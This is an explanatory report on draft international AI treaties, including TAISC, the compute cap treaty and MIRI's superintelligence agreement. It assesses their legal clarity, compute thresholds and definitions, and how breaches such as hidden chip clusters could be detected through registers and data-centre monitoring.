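# How legal scholars and governments have assessed proposed AI treaties

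## The draft treaties and the people who assess them

An AI treaty is a written agreement, binding under international law, in which states commit to limit or supervise the development of artificial intelligence. Since 2023, campaign groups, think tanks and researchers outside government have published their own drafts. The drafts mainly cover frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No state has negotiated any of these drafts. International lawyers, policy scholars, governments and UN officials have still commented extensively on AI treaties, but only occasionally on one of these drafts.

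*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects from earlier proposals the usual reasons for a treaty rather than national laws. The supply chain for AI hardware runs through many countries, so checking who is training what will probably require them to cooperate. Harm from a dangerous system would also cross borders. And states that compete with one another may neglect safety for fear of falling behind. A government that fears its rivals also has reason to doubt their promises, so the longest of the drafts has more articles on checking compliance than on the ban itself.

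### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Governments make a treaty in stages, and a state can drop out at any of them. Negotiators first settle the wording, which can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear arsenals in 1991. Negotiators then adopt the text. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the act that establishes a treaty's form and content, but adoption alone does not bind any state.

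States sign most large treaties subject to ratification. A state that has signed must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies, usually after a domestic procedure. In the United States, that procedure includes a two-thirds vote of the Senate for a formal treaty. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites and is a model for several of the AI proposals.

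Even a ratified treaty may not be in force yet. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that a treaty's text typically sets how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, and that it then binds only the states that have consented. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Miotti (2023) and Akash Wasil, is open to every state and names the UN Secretary-General as depositary, the official who keeps the treaty and its paperwork. It enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, so Iceland and Fiji alone could make the ban international law, with almost no effect on AI.

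A treaty does not bind non-parties, the states that have not accepted it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and all three acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but later left, and it acquired them too. Most observers still consider the NPT a success because it probably limited the number of nuclear states. A treaty against superintelligence would have less room for partial success if its drafters are right about the danger, because a single holdout could defeat its purpose.

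Treaties also differ in how much they settle at once. A prohibition treaty puts its main rule, a ban or a cap, in the text that states ratify. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Scholefield and colleagues cite the familiar example of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases and created a conference of the parties to adopt protocols. States can accept the convention and refuse a protocol, as the United States did when it ratified the climate convention but never the Kyoto Protocol. The two forms can also be combined, as in the ban on blinding laser weapons, which is a protocol to a broader convention on conventional weapons. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes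 as the first binding international AI treaty, is a framework convention.

Declarations, codes of conduct and recommendations create no legal duty. Many of the best-known international documents on AI are non-binding, including the OECD's AI Principles of 2019 and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence of 2021. States can agree to such documents quickly because there is nothing to ratify, and they can ignore them without breaking the law. Non-binding provisions can become binding over time, though. The Samoa Ombudsman gives the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states did not intend to be binding in 1948 and whose provisions have since become binding as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

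### The published texts

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) came first, in 2023. Its lead author was Tolga Bilge, a forecaster and master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), a press release from Bilge's team, presents TAISC as a first attempt at a concrete blueprint.

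TAISC relies on compute thresholds, which are limits on the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train an AI system. More training compute tends to produce a more capable system, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than anyone can predict what a model will be able to do. According to Scholefield and colleagues, TAISC would reserve the development of models above 10²³ FLOP for a single Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also establish an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

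Alongside the draft, Bilge's team launched an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, asking governments for compute thresholds, a joint laboratory, access to safe models and a commission to monitor compliance. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese researcher on AI safety and governance, signed it. They endorsed the call for a treaty and its broad components, which does not mean they approved TAISC's wording.

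Miotti and Wasil's compute cap treaty followed later the same year and draws on TAISC, the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its formal title is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, and it has fourteen articles. Article II bans the development, possession and use of systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of compute. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4, already on sale when the draft appeared, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the treaty, read literally, would have banned its use in any country that joined.

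In Article VI of the compute cap treaty, the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith towards an international agency that would verify compliance and adjust the thresholds. Until the agency exists, states would report their own large concentrations of advanced chips and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes a framework convention with three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. Protocols would contain the detailed rules. Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat a protocol on public safety as the most urgent. It would sort AI by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and riskier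 ones would need licences under common standards. Only an international joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist. The convention would have a council to make political decisions, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a mechanism for settling disputes.

The CIGI plan also contains a prohibition, in a subsidiary protocol that a core group of states could adopt first. It does not include treaty language. The paper calls its recommendations preliminary and leaves a model convention to later work.

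Scholefield, Martin and Barten end their review of proposals with one of their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which first proposed the idea in *Time* in 2024, according to Otto (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. Under the treaty, AI safety institutes, the public bodies several governments set up to test models, would choose a compute threshold and examine every model above it during training. The treaty has no standing ban, but if the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

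Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a FLOP figure. They add audits of developers' security and management, and would require cloud companies to report how much compute their customers use. An international body might carry out inspections, but states would handle enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues also reject a special exemption for an international laboratory, which both TAISC and the CIGI paper would grant. Their proposal is a few pages of bullet points, with no treaty articles.

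The most far-reaching text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, most likely human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published that November, contains fifteen articles and a long commentary. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in the compute cap treaty of 2023, and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ceiling is deliberately low; training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

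Several features of the MIRI draft have no counterpart in the compute cap treaty:

- Parties would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities.
- They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.
- They could, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force against a state or group that was trying to build superintelligence, including one outside the treaty.

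An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the arrangement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, subject to veto by the Council's members. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, describes a gradual route to this arrangement. The two governments would first jointly commit not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then track chips and notify each other of large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits.

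There are two drafts of "the MIRI treaty", so reviewers have to say which one they mean. One is the November text. The other is a web version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the web version's articles closely match the November text, but its institution is quite different. It creates an International Superintelligence Agency in which all parties have a vote, with a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats by right, the parties elect the other ten, and a simple majority decides most questions. The complaint that two powers would rule on everyone else's AI is therefore a serious one against the November text but largely doesn't apply to the web version.

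In a disclaimer in the web version, the writers also say that they are "not well-versed in international law", that their numbers are guesses, and that they expect negotiation and expert review before any real treaty. The introduction to the November articles omits the remark about international law but keeps the rest.

MIRI's drafters are right to expect redrafting. None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's summary deals with signature, ratification or entry into force, yet Article V gives parties 120 days from entry into force to gather their chips, so it is unclear when that period would begin. The commentary also mistakenly attributes the IAEA's Board of Governors to the NPT. Each party "shall not" develop superintelligence in the web version, but "does not" in the November version. Lawyers look at such verbs to judge whether states meant to bind themselves, and "shall" is the customary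 sign that they did. Other November articles still use "shall" or "agrees to ban", so the intention is hardly in doubt, but a foreign ministry's lawyers would want the wording to be consistent.

### Who assesses them, and what they assess

Only the compute cap treaty and the MIRI draft are clearly full texts that a lawyer can review clause by clause. Scholefield and colleagues place TAISC among the proposals written in the style of a multilateral treaty, though Bilge's team called it a "blueprint". The CIGI paper and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty describe what a treaty should contain, so critics can object to the design but not the wording.

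The people who comment on AI treaties ask different questions. International lawyers ask whether a text creates duties that a state could be held to, and whether it fits with existing law such as the UN Charter. Policy scholars tend to ask whether states would join and whether the treaty would work if they did. Governments are the only assessors who can turn a draft into law, but they seldom write reviews, so researchers have to infer their views from speeches, votes and what they accept or strike out in negotiations. UN officials can convene states and recommend a course of action, but they cannot bind anyone.

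Very little of the published commentary reviews a particular draft, probably because a campaign group's text has no legal standing and legal scholars can instead study a treaty that governments have negotiated, as GPPi did with the Council of Europe convention. The most detailed legal commentary on the MIRI draft is MIRI's own, which finds a precedent for nearly every article in arms control or domestic law. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows that states can put a mechanism into practice, not that the mechanism will be effective.

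The paper by Scholefield and colleagues is the closest thing to a comparative review, but they are advocates with their own proposal, they thank Bilge for comments, and they finished months before the MIRI draft appeared. They also describe each proposal as a whole rather than the treaty text alone, which can mislead a reader who wants to know what the text says. For example, they correctly report that Miotti and Wasil want a multinational consortium to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but that idea comes from a separate policy paper by the same pair. Article II of their treaty makes no such exception, and Article VI provides only that the future agency would research powerful systems and might one day lift the ban.

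Arguments about AI treaties in general are much more common. *Treaty-Following AI*, a work of legal scholarship, is a good example. It starts from the view that agreements on advanced AI face serious hurdles, including monitoring that states may find unpalatable and loopholes that states or their AI agents could exploit. As a remedy, it proposes designing AI agents that refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty. Its abstract mentions none of the five texts.

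Political statements are even weaker evidence of support for a particular draft. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (September 2025) reported that more than 200 signatories, including world leaders and Nobel laureates, wanted an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Supporting such an agreement does not mean supporting a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who worked on nuclear nonproliferation, called an AI safety treaty "feasible, practical, and achievable" in the PRWeb release, but he was backing the open letter's call for negotiations and offered no opinion on any article of TAISC. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in June 2023, months before Miotti and Wasil published their draft and cited his remark in support. Such statements count as official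 uptake of a draft only if there is a traceable link to it, such as a citation, a bill or a negotiating text that uses it.

General arguments about AI treaties can still be tested against the drafts, and they apply more strongly to some than to others. *Treaty-Following AI*, for example, raises the concern that states will not accept monitoring. The compute cap treaty requires a state to report its own hardware and agree to negotiate a protocol for outside investigators, which most governments could probably accept. The concern applies more strongly to the MIRI draft, under which a country that wanted to train a mid-sized model would have to open its training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, then wait for an American and a Chinese inspector in its data centre to sign the approval.

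## Whether the terms are clear enough to bind states

A treaty can only hold a state to duties that the state's lawyers can identify. Before a government lets a laboratory start a large training run, its officials must be able to tell whether the treaty allows it. If another party later complains, whoever judges the complaint must compare what happened with what the text forbids. When a term is vague, cautious states give up more than they agreed to, while bolder states go ahead and argue later about whether the treaty allowed it.

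*Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, a legal commentary, starts from the premise that no legal text is ever perfectly clear, and Pellet, in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, notes that most cases before international tribunals involve treaty interpretation. Under Article 31 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, lawyers must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any annexes. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning applies, which is why most technical treaties open with definitions.

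Under the compute cap treaty of 2023, a court would hear a case only if both sides agreed, so there may be no tribunal to interpret the terms. Foreign ministries would do most of the interpreting, each for its own side, which makes clear wording more valuable.

### Defining superintelligence

The MIRI draft defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in physical, social or cyber domains. Scher and colleagues adapted this from an American whistleblower bill and concede that it is "possibly too broad", because it may cover spellcheckers. They kept it broad because researchers might develop some other technique that a definition limited to machine learning would not cover. The breadth does little harm in practice, because almost all of the draft's duties apply to large training runs, clusters of chips and certain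 kinds of research rather than to AI as such. Spellcheckers, for example, are trained with less than 10²² FLOP, so they would not count as large training runs.

The definition of superintelligence is a much bigger problem. It covers any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A developer cannot test for that safely, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. Nor could a tribunal have conclusive proof of a breach, since that would require the AI to have destroyed humanity. It is also unclear under what conditions the AI must be able to do this. A system on an isolated computer might fall outside the definition until someone connects it to the internet.

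Article 31 doesn't help much, because although the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose are plain enough, neither would let a judge determine whether a particular model qualifies. The definition is also narrower than the usual idea of superintelligence. An AI that outperformed every living scientist but had no means of killing everyone would not meet it, although the same paper's introduction describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

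### The presumption clause

The drafters' solution is a sub-clause directly under the definition of superintelligence. If a developer lacks explicit authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body and its work violates the limits in Article IV, the development "shall be assumed" to have the aim of creating superintelligence. If a state trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and insisted that it only wanted a better translation tool, its accuser would have to prove only that the run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP and that nobody authorised it. Without the clause, the accuser would have to prove what the state intended or what the finished model could do. The case would therefore depend mostly on the compute threshold, not on the definition of superintelligence.

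Criminal law has long used this device. Singapore's courts presume that anyone carrying more than two grams of heroin means to traffic it, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond FLOPs*, an April 2026 article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn on domestic and EU rules, points out that a developer can still argue that its model is not dangerous. The clause in the MIRI draft offers no such defence afterwards, although a state can ask for an exemption beforehand. Article IV allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, among others.

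The clause may also be too broad. Article IV bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval above 10²², and "the limits described in Article IV" could mean either threshold. On the wider reading, a university that spent two weeks training a model on 16 H100 chips without filing the paperwork would count as trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that models of roughly that size have so far appeared innocuous. Because the draft permits sabotage or force as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, negotiators would need to settle which reading is right, which they could do by adding one sentence.

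### A worked example

Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model as about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that Scher and colleagues use as a reference point, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

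6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took slightly more than 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, over three times the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues kept that ceiling, and the lower threshold of 10²², in the 2026 conference version of their paper. A party that trained DeepSeek-V3 from scratch without authorisation would therefore breach the ceiling and, under the presumption clause, the ban on superintelligence as well.

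However, reaching the same capability takes less compute every year as researchers improve algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year. MIRI has since suggested a much faster rate in a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The table applies both rates to a model with the same capability as DeepSeek-V3.

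| Time after the original run | FLOP needed if it falls 3× a year | Status under the MIRI draft | FLOP needed if it falls 60× a year | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| One year | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned, just | 5.5 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Two years | 3.7 × 10²³ | Needs approval | 9 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |

At the slower rate, the model drops below the ceiling after about 13 months and needs no approval after a little over five years. At the faster rate, these changes happen after less than four months and about 17 months. The model's legal status would change even though the model itself would be no more or less dangerous.

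The drafters knew this and set the ceiling below the frontier to leave a margin. Article VIII also restricts research that would reduce the compute needed for training, so the decline should slow once the treaty is in force. But MIRI's November 2025 post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, assumes a gap of one to two years before that happens. By then, at the slower rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to a run of between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 2025 methods, and the margin below DeepSeek-V3 would be gone before the ban began. At the faster rate, it would be equivalent to at least 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI describes its ceiling as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. The draft's figure of 10²⁴ is best read as a placeholder that any government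 taking up the text would have to recalculate.

### The other two proposals

The compute cap treaty uses the same ceiling but defines its terms less carefully. Of the six alternatives in its definition of AI, five closely follow a 2018 American defence statute, and the last follows an OECD definition so wide that it arguably covers a thermostat. As with the MIRI draft, the wide definition matters little because the main ban depends on compute.

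The treaty separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute, so the scope of this ban depends on how the treaty defines those terms. It defines human-level AI as AI that achieves "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", without being confined to a narrow domain, and superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains". The text doesn't specify which humans or which tasks to use for the comparison. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether chatbots already on sale meet the definition of human-level AI, and this ban includes no presumption to settle the question. The same article also bans "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", which is an even vaguer category.

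Even the numerical thresholds are partly unclear. Miotti and Wasil base theirs on the compute "required to develop" a system, while the MIRI draft counts the operations in a training run. Under Miotti and Wasil's wording, if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a model from 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a tenth of that, the owner of the original model could argue that it is now legal. "Develop" might also include failed experiments and testing.

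The treaty's counting rule is worse, because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, meaning calculations on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now train large models mostly with shorter formats that need less computing power, and DeepSeek used an 8-bit format for most of the work on V3. Read literally, the treaty would count very little of that run. Converting the operations in proportion to their length would give a total of about 8 × 10²³, just under the ban, while counting every operation equally would give 3.3 × 10²⁴, well over it. A tribunal reading the treaty in good faith could easily correct "FLIP threshold" in Article XI, an obvious misprint. It would find the 32-bit rule harder to correct, because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires it to respect a special meaning the parties chose. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by counting either 16-bit equivalents or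 the operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, fixes almost nothing in advance. Scholefield and colleagues let the AI safety institutes set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it, possibly adding other measures. They have good reason to, since researchers disagree about whether to count only the compute used in the main phase of training or also the compute used to refine and run the model. The duty to pause likewise depends on the institutes finding a risk "unacceptable".

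This replaces a legal definition with a procedure. That can work well, because a state will know when it has received a decision even if it may not know what "unacceptable" means. But the proposal does not specify whose decision counts, so if the British institute finds a Chinese model unacceptable and the Chinese institute doesn't, it is unclear whether China must pause it. The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Until someone writes a voting rule, a state deciding whether to sign will find its duties less certain under this proposal than under the other two.

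### Objections to a fixed number

Lawyers who write about compute thresholds tend to accept that regulators need them but dislike relying on them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who practise at the law firm Cravath, favour a clear line because they think a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty, but they doubt that the line should be set in FLOP. Some dangerous models will fall below any threshold and some harmless ones will exceed it, because data, design and training methods matter as well as raw compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation rests on the assumption that ever-larger initial training runs are the main source of new capability, and that events have undermined this assumption.

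These authors are discussing domestic and EU law, where exceeding a threshold mostly brings paperwork. In California, a developer that exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP has to meet safety and transparency requirements. The MIRI draft's ceiling is a hundred times lower, and a developer that exceeds it has to stop. A badly set threshold therefore does more harm in a treaty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), published by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, "rather than an end in and of itself". The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the MIRI draft's band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP follow that advice, but the outright bans in the MIRI draft and the compute cap treaty do not.

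MIRI replies that a filter works only if there is time to act on its results. Developers learn what a model can do after training it, when a dangerous model may be impossible to contain, but they can estimate compute before training starts. Scher and colleagues add that numerical caps prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

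That precedent shows that a numerical limit doesn't prevent disputes over whether someone broke it. Everyone agreed what 150 kilotons meant, but the United States spent much of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding it, while seismologists argued over how to calculate the size of an explosion from its tremors. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure. Still, the reply is convincing on the main point. A rough measure is better than none, and nobody has proposed a test of dangerousness that a state could apply before training and a tribunal could apply afterwards.

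Inference, the computing a model does when people use it, is a bigger problem for the measure. Recent models often give better answers if they work on a problem for longer, so a developer might train a smaller, legal model and use more compute to run it. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a MIRI fellowship, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference, although the paper's token counts for one benchmark imply closer to 14 times. Extra inference also brings diminishing returns, and models with more training did better at every level of inference, which suggests that this workaround weakens a training cap but doesn't defeat it. Ruiloba Portilla is more worried that developers could use cheap inference to produce high-quality training data for the next model. The MIRI draft's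 definition of a training run covers only processes that adjust a model's parameters, so the compute used to generate that data probably wouldn't count.

### Revisable thresholds and unwritten annexes

Every side agrees that the numerical thresholds will go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told a California working group that some threshold is necessary but any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update. All three proposals allow revision, but they differ a lot in how well it would work.

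Under the compute cap treaty, the parties review the threshold at least once a year in Geneva, but the power to adjust it would belong to a future agency. Until that agency exists, the parties can discuss a new threshold, though the treaty has no voting rule for adopting one. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a three-year negotiation over the agency would let developers do 27 times as much with a training run of the same legal size.

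The MIRI draft handles this much better. The Coalition Technical Body can propose new thresholds, and its Director-General can change them immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council works by consensus, so either the United States or China could let a stricter limit expire. This answers the objection that a treaty is too slow to keep up with technology, provided the two governments still agree on the danger. Rapid changes create a smaller problem, because Article IV requires a party to halt any run it discovers above the thresholds, even midway, with no exception for runs that were legal when they began. A company could start a legal run in March, have to stop it in April, and be able to resume only with the Coalition Technical Body's permission.

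The MIRI draft relies on annexes to complete some of its definitions. These would set the exact meaning of "AI chip", list the chip-making equipment covered and specify the methods of monitoring, but nobody has written them. Leaving such details to separate documents is a reasonable approach. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies points out, in the notes to its web version of the draft, that countries agreed the details of nuclear inspections with the IAEA separately from the NPT. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also counts annexes as part of a treaty's context, so a good annex would count in a dispute. MIRI's own commentary would count only if the negotiating states adopted it.

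Annexes could fix most of the counting problems. MIRI acknowledges that some ambiguities remain in how to count FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that two models may differ only by a little extra training on the same base, so policymakers may prefer to regulate whole families of models. The MIRI draft needs a rule of this kind. It limits each further training run on an existing model to 10²³ FLOP, but Articles II and IV have no rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could put an old model through a hundred separate runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which needs approval, and end up with nearly 10²⁴ FLOP of further training. A tribunal might well treat these as a single run, but it would be safer to write that into the treaty, and to copy New York's new AI law, which also covers models trained on the outputs of a larger regulated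 model.

Annexes and thresholds do less to clarify the ban on research. The presumption clause applies only to breaches of Article IV, so the restrictions in Article VIII depend on their own wording, which covers training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. The earlier text, *Article VIII* in the web version, was clearer but far more sweeping. It restricted any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capability or efficiency, as well as all research into AI beyond machine learning. The newer version spares a lot of harmless work, but no one can measure what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically".

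The vagueness of this rule would affect individuals as well as governments, because each party must penalise researchers who break it, and most legal systems require that people can know in advance what is punishable. To address this, the draft creates a Research Controls division that classifies restricted work as controlled or banned and answers questions about the boundary. A graduate student with a promising idea for more efficient training could ask the division whether it was legal to pursue, but Article VIII sets no deadline for a reply.

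## Whether breaches could be detected and punished

People who call an AI treaty unenforceable may have a technical or a legal objection. The technical objection is that a state could train a forbidden model undetected. The legal objection is that nobody could make a powerful state stop, even if the breach were detected. Better monitoring would answer only the technical objection. For example, North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons even though seismologists around the world have recorded its tests.

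The MIRI draft has rules for every stage of enforcement, from declaring chips to using force. The compute cap treaty leaves most of this to a future agency, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves enforcement to its member states.

### Declaring the chips

Each party to the MIRI draft must register its large chip clusters with the Coalition Technical Body within 120 days, the same deadline as for gathering them in declared facilities. The register must list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and the party must update it at least every 90 days. A party that wants to move chips must give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips stay on the register until the Coalition Technical Body certifies their destruction, so a state can't report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

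A dishonest state would leave some chips off the register. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of this. Their answer is that sales records should show where most chips went, including those in secret government projects, because so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Foreign sales records would help much less with chips that China designs and makes itself.

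The time a hidden cluster would need to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP depends heavily on its size. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster exempt from the register, would take two years at half their maximum speed. The table applies that rate to larger clusters and gives Scher and colleagues' view of whether each would be found.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate cost in 2025 | Chance that others find them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
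|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3 billion | High | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | $300 million | Fairly high | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | $30 million | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | $3 million | Low below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | $500,000 | Low | 2 years |

A state could exceed the limit in less than two weeks with a cluster of a thousand chips, which foreign intelligence services might never find. In a year, that cluster could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the limit. The register and the sales records would probably expose a project as large as those of today's leading companies, but they couldn't show that no state had exceeded the limit. Because the limit is low, a small breach is less likely to be catastrophic, though that protection shrinks as algorithms improve.

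### Monitoring what the chips do

Registered chips can still run existing models, so somebody has to check that their owners aren't training new ones. Article VII of the MIRI draft requires continuous monitoring at every declared site, by whatever methods the Coalition Technical Body chooses. If the body can't verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

Scher and Thiergart reviewed possible methods for detecting breaches in November 2024. Inspectors could use simple ones immediately, such as counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave the building. Most of the more sophisticated methods would need years of research and development.

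One of the most promising methods would limit the speed of the connections between chips. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, whereas a model answering questions only needs to receive and send text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. Each group could serve users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code.

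Another method is a kind of audit, in which the owner records what each chip did and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to check that the results match. They would need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A third possibility is to attach a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work that the owner declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Measuring a data centre's electricity use from outside would be the least intrusive method, but a government determined to cheat could probably disguise its training.

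Most of the methods that are ready now thus put foreign inspectors inside the building, where they might learn secrets. More discreet methods depend on hardware that both sides would have to trust. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay, describes a discouraging precedent. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Yet according to the essay, the two countries never agreed on a computer chip that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on secure monitoring inside AI chips, and still expected the work to take two to five years.

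Monitoring would be harder still if running a model were itself dangerous. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. This is no longer a safe assumption. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could also monitor how much computing power a company uses to run its models internally, limit how long AI agents work on their own, and prevent those agents from starting training runs. To do this, inspectors would have to know a good deal about what the models were working on. Scher and colleagues concede that such verification might become impossible if governments wait too long.

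Research is the hardest activity to monitor, because a few people can do it on ordinary computers. The MIRI draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They admit that a small team working on a different approach to AI could escape notice. Such a team's success would also do the most to undermine a treaty that relies on counting chips.

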